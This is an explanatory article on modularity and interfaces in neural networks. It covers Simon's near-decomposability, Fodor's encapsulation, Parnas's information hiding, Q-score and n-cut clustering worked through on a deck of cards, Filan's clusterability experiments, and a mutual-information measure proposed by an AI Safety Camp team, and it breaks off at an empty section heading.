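# Modularity in Neural Networks and the Interfaces Between World Models and Planners

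## What modules and interfaces are, and why they matter for reading a network

A module is a part of a neural network that does distinct work and exchanges little with the other parts. Modularity is the extent to which a network divides into modules. An interface is a channel between two modules in which each kind of message keeps the same meaning from one use to the next. Both terms are older than modern machine learning. Engineers design modules and interfaces into software, and biologists and psychologists look for modules in organisms and minds. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network contains either, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand what would count as a module or an interface. The answer matters most to interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what it computes and why.

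### What a network consists of

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input to the network. A search for modules can therefore start from either the weights or the activations, and the two approaches may find different modules.

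Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, computing a number called the training loss, which is high when the outputs are poor, and adjusting the weights slightly to lower it. Nobody assigns a job to any neuron. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built.

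Most language models behind chatbots are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the vector before a layer and g is the layer's calculation, the vector afterwards is x + g(x). Some layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and others work on each token alone. This design makes modules hard to find. Since all the layers add to the same stream, an early layer can pass information to any later one, and the wiring diagram shows few boundaries.

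Single neurons are often poor units of study as well, so researchers speak of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. A passage from Anthropic that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog describes features as linear combinations of neuron activations and calls them better units of analysis than neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Ten thousand neurons form almost fifty million such pairs. Storing more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. It works only while few features are active at once, because if cat and chair occur together, all three neurons fire and bread seems to be present too. Because the features overlap, these three neurons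 also cannot be divided into separate groups that each represent one feature.

To find out what a part does, researchers often ablate it. They set its activations to zero, or to their average value, and see which abilities the network loses.

### Simon, Fodor and Parnas on separate parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, separated parts by how strongly they interact. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asks the reader to picture a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later the cubicles of any one room are at nearly the same temperature while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is almost uniform. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, and all the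 cubicles have the same heat capacity, then

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. List the cubicles room by room, and the large coefficients all fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, with nothing outside the blocks above some small number ε. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. Over short periods each block behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, and one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

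Simon admits that very few of the systems one could write down have this property, but he thought it common in nature because complex systems are much faster to assemble from stable parts. He compares two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are sometimes interrupted by the telephone. One builds from stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, so a call undoes only the subassembly he is working on. The other loses the whole unfinished watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes roughly four thousand times as long. It is far from obvious whether training a network involves similar interruptions that undo unfinished work.

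Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, focused more on what information a system can use than on how much passes between systems. In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) listed properties that modular cognitive systems are likely to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) counts nine, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter, and treats informational encapsulation as more or less essential. A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information stored elsewhere while processing its inputs. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

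Whether a system counts as encapsulated depends on where one draws its boundary. People who hear the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" report hearing "da". This is evidence against encapsulation if the system is hearing alone, but not if it is a speech perception system that takes in both sound and lip movements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The same difficulty arises in a neural network, which has no natural boundaries. The researcher has to choose the partition, the division of the units into groups that do not overlap and together cover the network.

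Fodor thought that perception and language are modular, but that the central systems that settle beliefs and decide what to do are not. If he was right about people, a planner (the part of a system that searches for actions leading to a goal) is an unpromising place to look for encapsulation, since a good plan may need anything the agent knows. Later writers such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that reasoning and planning are modular too, but they use a looser conception of a module, so some of the long dispute over modules in the mind has been about what the word means. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006), for example, defines a module by its functional specialisation and drops Fodor's requirements of encapsulation and automatic operation.

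Software designers asked what a programmer working on one part of a program must know about another. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that takes lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has a module for each step: input, rotation, sorting and output. These modules all depend on the format in which the program stores the text, so changing that format means changing every module. The alternative design gives storage its own module. Other modules call its functions to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line five, without depending on how the text is stored. A new storage format requires changes only to the storage module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides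 a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

Parnas observed that the two programs could be identical once assembled. The boundaries between modules exist in the documents and source code that people work from, and the running program need not preserve them. This should concern anyone looking for modules in a trained network, which has only a running form. If the network contains interfaces, they must appear in its activity, as messages whose meaning stays the same from one input to the next. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (Ruthenis, 2022) uses "interface" in this sense and argues that researchers should study such channels first, especially those between a planner and a world model, the part that represents the state of the environment and how it changes.

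A doctors' surgery and the pharmacy next door show how the three ideas differ. The pair is nearly decomposable because the doctors and nurses talk all day, as do the pharmacists, but only a few prescriptions pass between the buildings. The pharmacy is encapsulated because the pharmacist cannot open the patients' records and works from the prescription and her own reference books. The prescription is an interface because a drug name and a dose mean the same thing on every prescription, and it hides information because the doctor need not know how the pharmacy arranges its shelves.

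Now suppose the pharmacist gets a login to the patients' records and uses it once a week. Traffic between the buildings is still light, but the records are no longer encapsulated. Suppose instead that the doctors and the pharmacist agree on a new private code every Monday. The prescriptions are as few as before and the pharmacist still sees nothing else, but an outsider who has deciphered last week's code cannot read this week's prescriptions. Or suppose the doctors keep the standard form but send so many prescriptions that the pharmacy's activity follows the surgery's minute by minute. The interface is still intact, but the two are no longer nearly independent.

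### Four questions about one network

Work on modularity in neural networks has pursued at least four questions, often under the same name.

To test whether a network's connections form clusters, a researcher treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and looks for groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them. The Q score and the n-cut are two measures of how well the network divides into such groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley reported that, under many conditions, networks trained with certain common techniques, along with image classifiers, divided into clusters significantly better than random networks with the same distribution of weights (CHAI, 2021). But weights are an imperfect guide to how much signal passes between groups. If two neurons in one group always have equal activations and feed a neuron in another group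 with weights of 5 and −5, the graph shows two strong links between the groups, but the two inputs always cancel.

To find out whether the parts exchange little information, a researcher has to run the network and look at activations. It is hard to distinguish information that one part sent to the other from information that both parts got from the same source. Two parts that never communicate may each hold a near-copy of the input, so the activations of either one reveal almost everything about the other's. Measuring only how much the parts have in common would then wrongly suggest heavy exchange.

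One sign of modularity is that a researcher can remove one ability and keep the rest. Similarly, people with brain damage can lose the ability to recognise faces, or to see motion, and keep other abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this selective loss from encapsulation, and also from strong localisation, since one piece of neural circuitry can serve several functions. *LLM Modularity*, by the pseudonymous researcher NickyP (2023), uses the word separability for language models. Its main test is to prune a model until it can no longer write code, then check how much else it can still do. An ability may be separable even if its neurons are scattered through the network, provided nothing else relies on them. It may also be hard to remove because the network holds two copies.

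*Do the parts match concepts that people use?* Interpretability researchers would most like to know this, and good results on the other questions do not settle it. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) tested it by adding a term to the training loss that discourages interference between clusters. This produced the intended clusters, but automated methods did not find them obviously specialised. The evidence is not conclusive, because an automated method may miss a specialisation that has no convenient name. Still, the result suggests that separating clusters may not be enough to make them match recognisable concepts. The training did make the network easier to study by shrinking its circuits, the sets of components that a researcher has to trace to explain a given behaviour.

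### What a modular network would offer

Dividing a network into modules can reduce the work of understanding it. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact in a way that matters. If the neurons are divided into ten modules of a hundred, only 49,500 of those pairs lie inside a module. The other 450,000 reduce to 45 channels between modules, if each channel has a simple description. Whether it does depends on the interface between the modules. If the messages on a channel change their meaning from one input to the next, a researcher has to decode them again for each input, and much of the saving disappears.

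Parnas expected modular programming to let people study a system one module at a time, and Simon thought near-decomposability was a major reason people can understand complex systems at all. Simon added that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. Interpretability researchers could likewise miss the parts of a network that aren't modular. The parts they have managed to explain will tend to be the separable ones, so their results could make a network look modular even if most of it is not.

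It would be even more useful if a network held its goal in a separate part. Researchers could then read the goal before anyone used the system, or replace it without changing the system's knowledge and skills. In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research together, proposed finding the goal inside a weak and harmless system, freezing the weights that hold it, and training the rest of the network until it was much more capable. The team doubted that this would work. The plan would require more than clustered weights. Researchers would have to recognise the goal and be able to change it without damaging other parts of the network, and the rest of the network would have to keep using that part in the same way as it became more capable.

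Only a few people were involved, and most knew one another's work. In November 2019 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked why biological evolution produces modular organisms while simulated evolution usually does not (the date is from *Modularity*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject). A team at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, which included Logan Smith, worked on a training loss that would reward modularity but ran out of time before it could fit the pieces together. Wentworth mentored the 2022 camp team of Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, whose posts are collected in McDougall's *Selection Theorems* (2022). Wentworth also guided Stephen Fowler and Nicky Pochinkov, who posts as NickyP, in the 2022 round of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research. Fowler's *Identification of Natural Modularity* (2022) treats the problem in graph theory. The programme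 also produced *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), a study of Meta's OPT language models prompted by the conjecture that larger networks become modular by default. On 29 December 2022 Thane Ruthenis published his case for interfaces, in which he urged readers to follow the work of McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq on what modularity is.

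## Modularity as clusters in the graph of weights

Network scientists divide graphs into clusters to find circles of friends, or groups of proteins that work together. Their methods need only a list of nodes and the strength of the link between each pair, so a researcher can look for clusters in a trained network's weights without running the network. A module must also do a distinct part of the computation, so a cluster found this way is not necessarily a module.

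### Turning a network into a graph

The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron becomes a node in the graph, and a weight w between two neurons becomes a link of strength |w|. The graph omits the sign of the weight, on the grounds that a weight of −3 has as much influence as a weight of 3. It also omits the direction of the signal and the constant b that each neuron adds to its inputs.

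Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel. To represent such a network as a graph, researchers usually treat each channel as one node and set the strength of the link between two channels by the overall size of the weights between them. Others ignore the weights and link neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The 2022 AI Safety Camp team thought that none of these choices was uniquely justified.

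The choice matters because two networks can compute the same function and have different graphs. Suppose a neuron receives a weight of 1 from group A, sends a weight of 1 to group B, and replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying its incoming weight and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large on every input. If its outgoing weight is also divided by 10, group B receives the same input as before, so the network's outputs don't change. But in the graph, the neuron now has a link of 10 to group A and a link of 0.1 to group B, so a clustering method will place it with A. Scaling the other way would place it with B. Anyone who clusters weights therefore has to choose a scaling convention first, and the clusters depend partly on it.

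### The Q score

Write wᵢⱼ for the strength of the link between nodes i and j. A node's degree is the total strength of its links. Let m be the total strength of all the links in the graph, so that the degrees of all the nodes add up to 2m. For a group c, let m_c be the total strength of the links inside it and d_c the sum of its nodes' degrees. The Q score of a partition is then

Q = Σ_c [ m_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

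The term m_c/m is the share of link strength that lies inside group c. The term (d_c/2m)² is the share that would lie there by chance if every link were cut in half and the loose ends rejoined at random. A fraction d_c/2m of the ends belong to group c, so the chance that both ends of a link belong to it is the square of that fraction. If the whole graph is one group, both terms are 1, so Q is 0. Q approaches 1 when there are many groups with no links between them.

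A high Q is weak evidence of modularity by itself. Researchers search many partitions and keep the one with the highest Q, and even a random graph has some partition that scores well by chance. *Modular organization in the reductive evolution of protein-protein interaction networks* compares the protein networks of two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Buchnera*. On one dataset, *Buchnera* has a Q of 0.460 and *E. coli* has 0.409, while randomised versions of these networks score 0.423 and 0.329 respectively. Subtracting the randomised scores leaves 0.037 for *Buchnera* and 0.080 for *E. coli*, so *E. coli* looks more modular after the correction, even though its raw Q is lower.

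Research on how modularity evolves often uses a normalised score that builds in this correction:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Here Q_rand is the average score of networks with the same nodes but randomly assigned links, and Q_max is the highest score such a network could reach. Qm is 0 for a network that clusters no better than a random one and 1 for a network that clusters as well as possible. The AI Safety Camp team used Qm in its first experiments, for lack of a better measure.

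Q also overlooks small clusters in large graphs, and normalising does not fix this. An example is a ring of 24 groups of five nodes, with a link between every two nodes in the same group and a single link from each group to the next. A person looking at a drawing of this graph would see 24 clusters, and that partition has a Q of 0.867. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises Q to 0.871, so maximising Q favours twelve clusters of ten. This happens because of the chance term. In a graph this large, random rejoining would put fewer than one link on average between two groups of five, so a single link counts as a sign that they belong together. The problem appears here with only 120 nodes, and a neural network may have millions.

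### The normalised cut

The n-cut uses the same quantities differently. For each group, it takes the share of connection weight that leaves the group, and then adds up the shares:

n-cut = Σ_c (d_c − 2m_c) / d_c

The degrees in d_c count each link inside the group twice, once from each end, so d_c − 2m_c is the total strength of the links that leave the group. Suppose a walker moves from node to node, choosing among the links at each node with probability proportional to their strength. After a long walk, a group's term in the n-cut is the probability that a walker inside the group leaves it at the next step. A low n-cut means that walkers tend to stay in their group.

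Stephen Fowler started from the n-cut in *Identification of Natural Modularity*. He reasoned that if there is a natural notion of modularity, functions related to it should already be in wide use. He wanted to develop the n-cut into a scale-free measure, which can compare partitions with different numbers of groups. His test case was a deck of cards.

### A deck of cards as a graph

Let each of the 52 cards in a deck be a node, and let two cards be linked if they share a suit or a face value. The seven of hearts is linked to the twelve other hearts and the three other sevens. Every other card likewise has 15 links, so the deck has 390 links in total.

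If the deck is divided into its four suits, each card has 12 links within its suit and 3 to other suits, so 3/15, or 0.2, of each suit's connection weight goes to other suits. The n-cut is the sum of this fraction over the four suits, 0.8. Of the 390 links, 312 join cards of the same suit, a share of 0.8. The share expected by chance is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, so Q is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

If we divide the deck into its thirteen face values, each card has 3 links inside its group and 12 to other groups. A fraction 0.8 of each group's weight then goes to other groups, so the n-cut is 13 × 0.8 = 10.4, and Q falls to 0.2 − 1/13, or about 0.12. If we divide the deck into two piles of two suits each, each card has 13 links inside its pile and 2 to the other pile. The n-cut is then 2 × 2/15, or about 0.27, and Q is 13/15 − 1/2, or about 0.37.

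| Division of the deck | Groups | N-cut | N-cut ÷ groups | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs of suits | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Suits | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Face values | 13 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Single cards | 52 | 52 | 1 | −0.02 |

Fowler's post gives 10.4 for the face values but 0.2 for the suits. The 0.2 is the n-cut divided by four, so the two figures are on different scales. His main point still holds. The n-cut is lowest for a single pile and rises with the number of groups, so we can use it to compare two ways of dividing the deck into four groups, but not to decide whether four groups are better than two.

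A commenter on the post suggested dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k. This gives the chance that a link-end in a randomly chosen group leads out of that group. The scores are then comparable across different numbers of groups, since 0.2 for the suits and 0.8 for the face values are both proportions. But the suits still do not get the best score. Two pairs of suits score 0.13, which is better than 0.2, and a single pile gets the best possible score of 0. Large groups keep more of their links just because they are large.

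Q includes an allowance for size. When all the groups have the same total degree, as in every row of the table,

Q = 1 − (n-cut)/k − 1/k

The last term penalises a partition for having few groups. On the deck, this works well enough that no division of the cards, into any number of groups, has a higher Q than the suits. The penalty is not reliable in general, because on the ring of 24 groups it was too weak to stop neighbouring groups from merging.

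### Natural module numbers

Fowler tried to solve the problem of scale by counting ties for the best partition. He found that several ways of splitting the deck in two were equally good, since hearts could go with spades, diamonds or clubs, but that there was only one best way to split it in four. He therefore defined a natural module number as a k for which exactly one partition into k groups has the lowest n-cut.

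The idea is that a natural partition should be easy to communicate. Describing an arbitrary partition requires the number of groups and further information to distinguish it from other partitions with the same number of groups. If k is a natural module number, k alone is enough to identify the partition. Fowler also wanted the definition to connect modularity with the transmission of information, and hoped to extend it from simple graphs to weighted graphs and eventually to neural networks.

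He gives the natural module numbers of the deck as 1, 4, 13 and 52. The definition does not in fact allow 13, as one can check by counting links, a calculation that his post does not include. A card in a group of s cards can have at most s − 1 neighbours inside the group, so at least 16 − s of its 15 links must leave. (They all leave if s is 1.) The group therefore loses at least (16 − s)/15 of its weight. Adding this up over k groups, whose sizes total 52, gives

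n-cut ≥ (16k − 52)/15

with equality exactly when the cards in each group all have links to one another. For thirteen groups the lowest possible value is (16 × 13 − 52)/15 = 10.4. The face values reach it, but so does every other division into thirteen groups of mutually linked cards. One could keep three suits whole, for instance, and cut the fourth into ten pieces in any way at all. Thirteen has a huge number of best partitions, so it is not a natural module number.

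Four passes. The formula gives 0.8 for four groups, and only groups of mutually linked cards can reach that score. No such group is larger than a suit, so four of them can cover the deck only if they are the four suits. The numbers 1 and 52 also pass, but they would pass for any graph of 52 nodes, because there is only one way to put all the nodes in a single group and only one way to give each node its own. The definition therefore identifies the suits but not the face values. For two groups, there are seven best partitions, not the three that Fowler counted, because separating one suit from the other three scores 0.2 + 0.067, the same as dividing the suits into two pairs.

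Another commenter objected that many other rules also pick out partitions that take little information to specify. One could choose, among the partitions with the lowest n-cut for their k, the one whose groups are closest to equal in size. This rule doesn't single out the partition by face value either. Grouping the four aces together and splitting the remaining twelve cards of each suit into three groups of four also gives thirteen groups of four mutually linked cards, which tie with the face values on n-cut and equality of size.

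The definition is even less help for a neural network, whose links have weights like 0.3172 and 0.3168, so that exact ties between partitions almost never happen. If a tiny random amount were added to the strength of every link in the deck, each k from 1 to 52 would almost certainly have a single best partition, and every number would be natural. Fowler recognised this and proposed counting two partitions as rivals only if their n-cuts are nearly equal and the partitions are far apart, which requires a measure of distance between partitions. He had at least five candidate measures and no reason yet to prefer one. A commenter who welcomed the attempt had never seen a well-motivated procedure for choosing k, and thought that research on modularity would need one.

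### How spectral clustering finds the groups

There are more than 10⁴⁷ ways to divide 52 cards into groups, so nobody can score them all. One quick method for raising Q starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes into neighbouring groups as long as Q goes up. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats. For the n-cut, the usual method is spectral clustering, which replaces the search with a linear algebra problem.

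The method begins by giving each node a number x in such a way that strongly linked nodes get similar numbers. This means keeping the sum

Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

small, with the sum taken over all links. Giving every node the same number would make it zero but would tell us nothing, so the method looks for further sets of numbers that are independent of that one. The solutions are eigenvectors of a table called the normalised Laplacian. If every node has the same degree d and W is the table of link strengths, the Laplacian is I − W/d, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each node, that the Laplacian merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue means that the numbers vary little across strong links.

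To find k groups, one computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each node k numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space. Nodes that belong together end up close to one another in this space, so a standard clustering algorithm can then sort them into groups.

For the deck of cards, the eigenvalues are 0 (once), 4/15 (three times), 13/15 (twelve times) and 17/15 (36 times). The first four eigenvectors depend only on a card's suit, so they map the 52 cards to four points, one for each suit. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue, from 0.27 to 0.87, usually indicates that a graph has four clusters. The sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is never larger than the lowest n-cut for k groups. Here the sum is 0 + 3 × 4/15 = 0.8, which equals the n-cut of the suits, so no division into four groups could have a lower n-cut. On most graphs the sum is below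 the lowest n-cut, and spectral clustering finds a good partition without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

The next twelve eigenvectors depend only on a card's face value. The eigenvectors therefore capture both ways of sorting the deck, but a partition can express only one, because it has to put the seven of hearts with either the hearts or the sevens. A neuron that contributes to two functions would create the same difficulty.

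### Clusters in trained networks

Daniel Filan and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI applied these tools to trained networks in 2020 and 2021. Filan explains the aim in his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). Most interpretability researchers study which features a network represents, but Filan wanted to know whether one could also read a network as a computer program with several steps. That would require parts that operate independently enough to study in isolation and that carry out distinct, understandable subroutines.

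An n-cut means little without a baseline, because a network can get a low n-cut just from having layers. For example, a perceptron with seven equal layers of neurons and equal weights between all neighbouring layers has nothing that divides it into modules. But if one group contains the first four layers and the other contains the last three, only the links between the fourth and fifth layers cross the boundary, and the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/5, or about 0.34. A partition that splits every layer in half, as one might expect if two modules worked side by side, has an n-cut of 1.

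The shape of the weight distribution also affects how well a partition scores. If training leaves a network with a few very large weights and many small ones, a partition can score well by keeping the two neurons joined by each large weight in the same group. A researcher who compared such a network with an untrained one might then mistake a change in weight sizes for a change in the network's organisation.

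Filan's comparison deals with both problems. It shuffles the entries in the table of weights between each pair of neighbouring layers, which keeps the layers and the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of n-cuts expected by chance. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than almost all of its shuffled versions, the difference is due to the arrangement of its weights.

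Pruning a network sets many of its weights, usually the smallest, to zero, and the positions of the zeros are a kind of structure. Filan therefore used two kinds of shuffle for pruned perceptrons trained on small images of handwritten digits and of clothing. One moves all the entries around, including the zeros. The other leaves the zeros in place and shuffles only the surviving weights. If a network is more clustered than its shuffles of the first kind but not those of the second, its clusters come from which links exist, and the strengths of the surviving links add nothing.

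Filan tested perceptrons, small convolutional networks, and larger image classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet. For three of the designs, he also measured the n-cuts of 100 networks with random weights. He found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often, though not always, more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. The comparison with shuffled versions is more informative because it controls for the sizes of the weights.

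In their first report, in 2020, Filan and his colleagues found that training and pruning together made perceptrons more clusterable than untrained ones, and often significantly more clusterable than random networks with the same sparse set of weights. The effect was much larger with dropout, which silences a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. This is surprising, because dropout might be expected to spread each function across many neurons and make the network less clusterable.

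The researchers also tried to produce clusters deliberately. They added a term to the training loss that rewards clusterability, which is possible because the eigenvalues of the Laplacian change smoothly with the weights. Separately, they started training from weights that were already clustered. In perceptrons, these methods made networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. The 2025 study of cross-cluster modularity used a similar training penalty. For perceptrons on small tasks, ordinary training may therefore produce networks that are less clusterable than they could be at similar accuracy.

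It is less clear how much we can learn from the statistical significance of these results. Filan reports one-sided p-values, which estimate how often a shuffled network would have an n-cut as low as the trained network's. If the shuffled n-cuts lie very close together, a trained network's n-cut can be lower than nearly all of them, but by a margin too small to help anyone understand the network. The difference can be small even when the raw score looks respectable, as in the *Buchnera* network, which has a Q of 0.460 against 0.423 for randomised versions.

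In a footnote to a 2022 list of proposed experiments, the AI Safety Camp team wrote that, according to Filan, the researchers had repeated their experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more modularity than chance would produce. This report is second-hand, and the footnote doesn't name the measure or give any numbers, so it can't overturn the published results. It is also compatible with them, since a network's weights may form clusters by n-cut but not by another measure. But it does make it harder to treat a low n-cut as a sign of modularity in general.

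Filan says that clusters are useful for understanding a network only if they have some functional relevance. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a related study by Casper, Hod and colleagues, measures both how well clusters separate and how far they perform recognisable functions.

### What the weights leave out

The AI Safety Camp team argued that metrics like Q and the n-cut measure the wrong thing, because weights show only where signals could travel, not how much information the parts exchange.

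The graph of weights leaves out the constants that neurons add to their inputs, so it can show a strong link to a neuron that does nothing. Suppose a neuron receives a signal between 0 and 1 through a weight of 3, adds a constant, and replaces negative values with zero. It passes on every signal if the constant is 0, but if the constant is −4, the sum is never higher than −1 and the neuron always outputs zero. The graph is the same in both cases. If the inactive neuron sat between two otherwise separate groups, its links would make them look connected.

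Neurons can also be silent because of the data. A neuron that responds only to snow will never fire if the network's inputs are all photographs of beaches. Whether to count its links depends on whether one cares about what the network does on its usual inputs or what it could do on others. Someone worried about rare and dangerous behaviour might want to count them. The weights alone cannot determine which choice is right, since they do not record which inputs the network will receive.

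Signals that cancel also make two groups look more connected than they are. In the earlier example, two links with weights of 5 and −5 together carry nothing, and dropping the signs removes the only evidence that they cancel. Choosing different units as nodes can sometimes remove such cancellations, but the standard graph has one node for each neuron. Small weights can cause the opposite error. A weight of 0.01 looks negligible, but if the input neuron has activations in the thousands, its signal may be the main influence on the neuron that receives it.

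Transformers pose a more basic problem, because it is unclear what their graph should be. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and they compute how much each token draws on every other separately for each input. A pronoun may draw almost entirely on the second word in one sentence and on the tenth in another, so no fixed weight gives the strength of the link. Researchers could average the strength over many inputs, but then the graph would depend on the choice of inputs, and the method would lose the advantage of needing only the weights.

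The residual stream makes transformers even harder to cluster. If each of its coordinates is a node, almost every node has a short path to every other. Each coordinate also carries its old value forward to the next layer, which amounts to an untrained link of strength 1. Including these links would tend to produce one cluster per coordinate, running the whole depth of the network, but leaving them out would hide the path from early layers to late ones. The camp team did not expect measures designed around a network's architecture to carry over from convolutional networks to transformers, and these difficulties support that view.

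The best argument for graph measures is that they take little compute. Computing an n-cut takes one pass through the weights and no data, whereas measuring the information that two groups exchange means running the network over many inputs, possibly again for every partition considered. The camp team hoped that Q would at least correlate with modularity in the sense they cared about in many real networks. If it did, one could use Q for most of the search through possible partitions and occasionally use the information measure to correct the search or check the final answer.

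Early evidence on whether the correlation holds was mixed. The team compared a measure based on the size of the weights with one based on derivatives, meaning how much one neuron's activation changes when another's changes slightly. The results were so different that one measure might find statistically significant modularity in a network where the other found none. The team proposed training a tiny network on a simple task, applying all the competing measures to the same solution, and comparing the resulting partitions. They also suggested deliberately building networks for which a given measure gives misleading results, to see how hard this is and whether ordinary training might produce anything similar. The rescaled neuron above suggests that this is easy for the n-cut, since a few multiplications can move a neuron from one cluster to another without changing what the network computes.

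## Modularity as limited exchange of information

In July 2022 the AI Safety Camp team proposed measuring modularity by how much information the parts of a network exchange while it runs, instead of using the graph of weights. The team roughly defined modules as parts that communicate more within themselves than with each other. The difficulty was deciding what counts as communication and how to measure it.

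### True names

The team described its goal as finding the "true name" of modularity. The phrase comes from the team's mentor, John Wentworth, who explains it in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). A true name is a mathematical formulation of a concept that still works when somebody optimises hard against it. Most measures fail this test, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In a story Wentworth retells, a Soviet nail factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

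Mutual information is his example of a formulation that holds up. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design the device to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals. An adversary may still recover something, because correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², their correlation is zero, but anyone who sees that Y is 0 knows X exactly. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits. If the engineers had made the mutual information zero, the adversary could have learned nothing about the internal signals from the radio signal.

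The same problem would arise if anyone trained networks to score well on a measure of modularity. For example, training could lower the n-cut just by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular.

Modularity may not have a true name. A commenter on Wentworth's essay asked what the true name of a crab would be. "Module", like "crab", could be a handy label for things that resemble one another but share no exact definition. The long dispute over modules in the mind is some reason to suspect this. A formulation passes Wentworth's test for a true name if one can prove, and confirm by experiment, that systems fitting it also have the other properties people expect of the concept. The camp team had no such proof for its proposal and called it a building block for a measure.

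### Constraints on a measure

Before looking for a formula, the team listed the properties a good one should have. Modularity has to be relative to a partition, because the amount of information the modules exchange depends on what the modules are. The team wanted to score the possible partitions and take the highest score as the network's modularity, on the grounds that the best-scoring partition is the most natural one.

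The team also described two extreme cases. A network is perfectly modular if its modules exchange no information, like two separate networks stored in one file. It is perfectly anti-modular if every pair of groups shares the same amount of information, so that no partition is better than any other. A measure has to exclude the trivial case of a single group containing the whole network, which also exchanges nothing because nothing lies outside it.

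A good measure should also apply at several levels, so that we can look for modules inside a module. Bodies have organs, organs have cells, and cells have proteins with parts of their own.

Finally, modularity should depend on the flow of information, not on the architecture. A neuron that never fires should not affect the score, however large its weights are. The team also wanted this constraint because it hoped for a theorem stating when evolution or training favours modular solutions, and it suspected that modularity is closely tied to abstraction, which involves keeping some information and discarding the rest. The team admitted that its simplest version of this idea, that a network's abstractions literally are its modules, was naive.

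### Mutual information

Let B and C be the activations of two neurons. Activations are continuous numbers, so the team suggested sorting them into, say, ten buckets and treating each bucket as one value. The mutual information is then

I(B;C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂ [ P(b,c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and P(b,c) is the share of inputs on which B has the value b and C has the value c. If B and C are independent, P(b,c) equals P(b)P(c), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If B and C are always the same fair coin toss, each of the two possible pairs has probability ½ where independence would give ¼. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so they share one bit. The formula can also be written as

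I(B;C) = Σ P(b) P(c|b) log₂ [ P(c|b) / P(c) ]

This version compares how likely each value of C is once we know B with how likely it was before.

Counting bits is more informative than counting the numbers passed between neurons. A neuron with ten incoming connections receives ten numbers, but it may react only to whether their total is above zero. It then receives 1 bit of information if the total is above zero on half of the inputs, and only 0.47 bits if the total is above zero on nine inputs in ten.

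### Why shared information is not exchanged information

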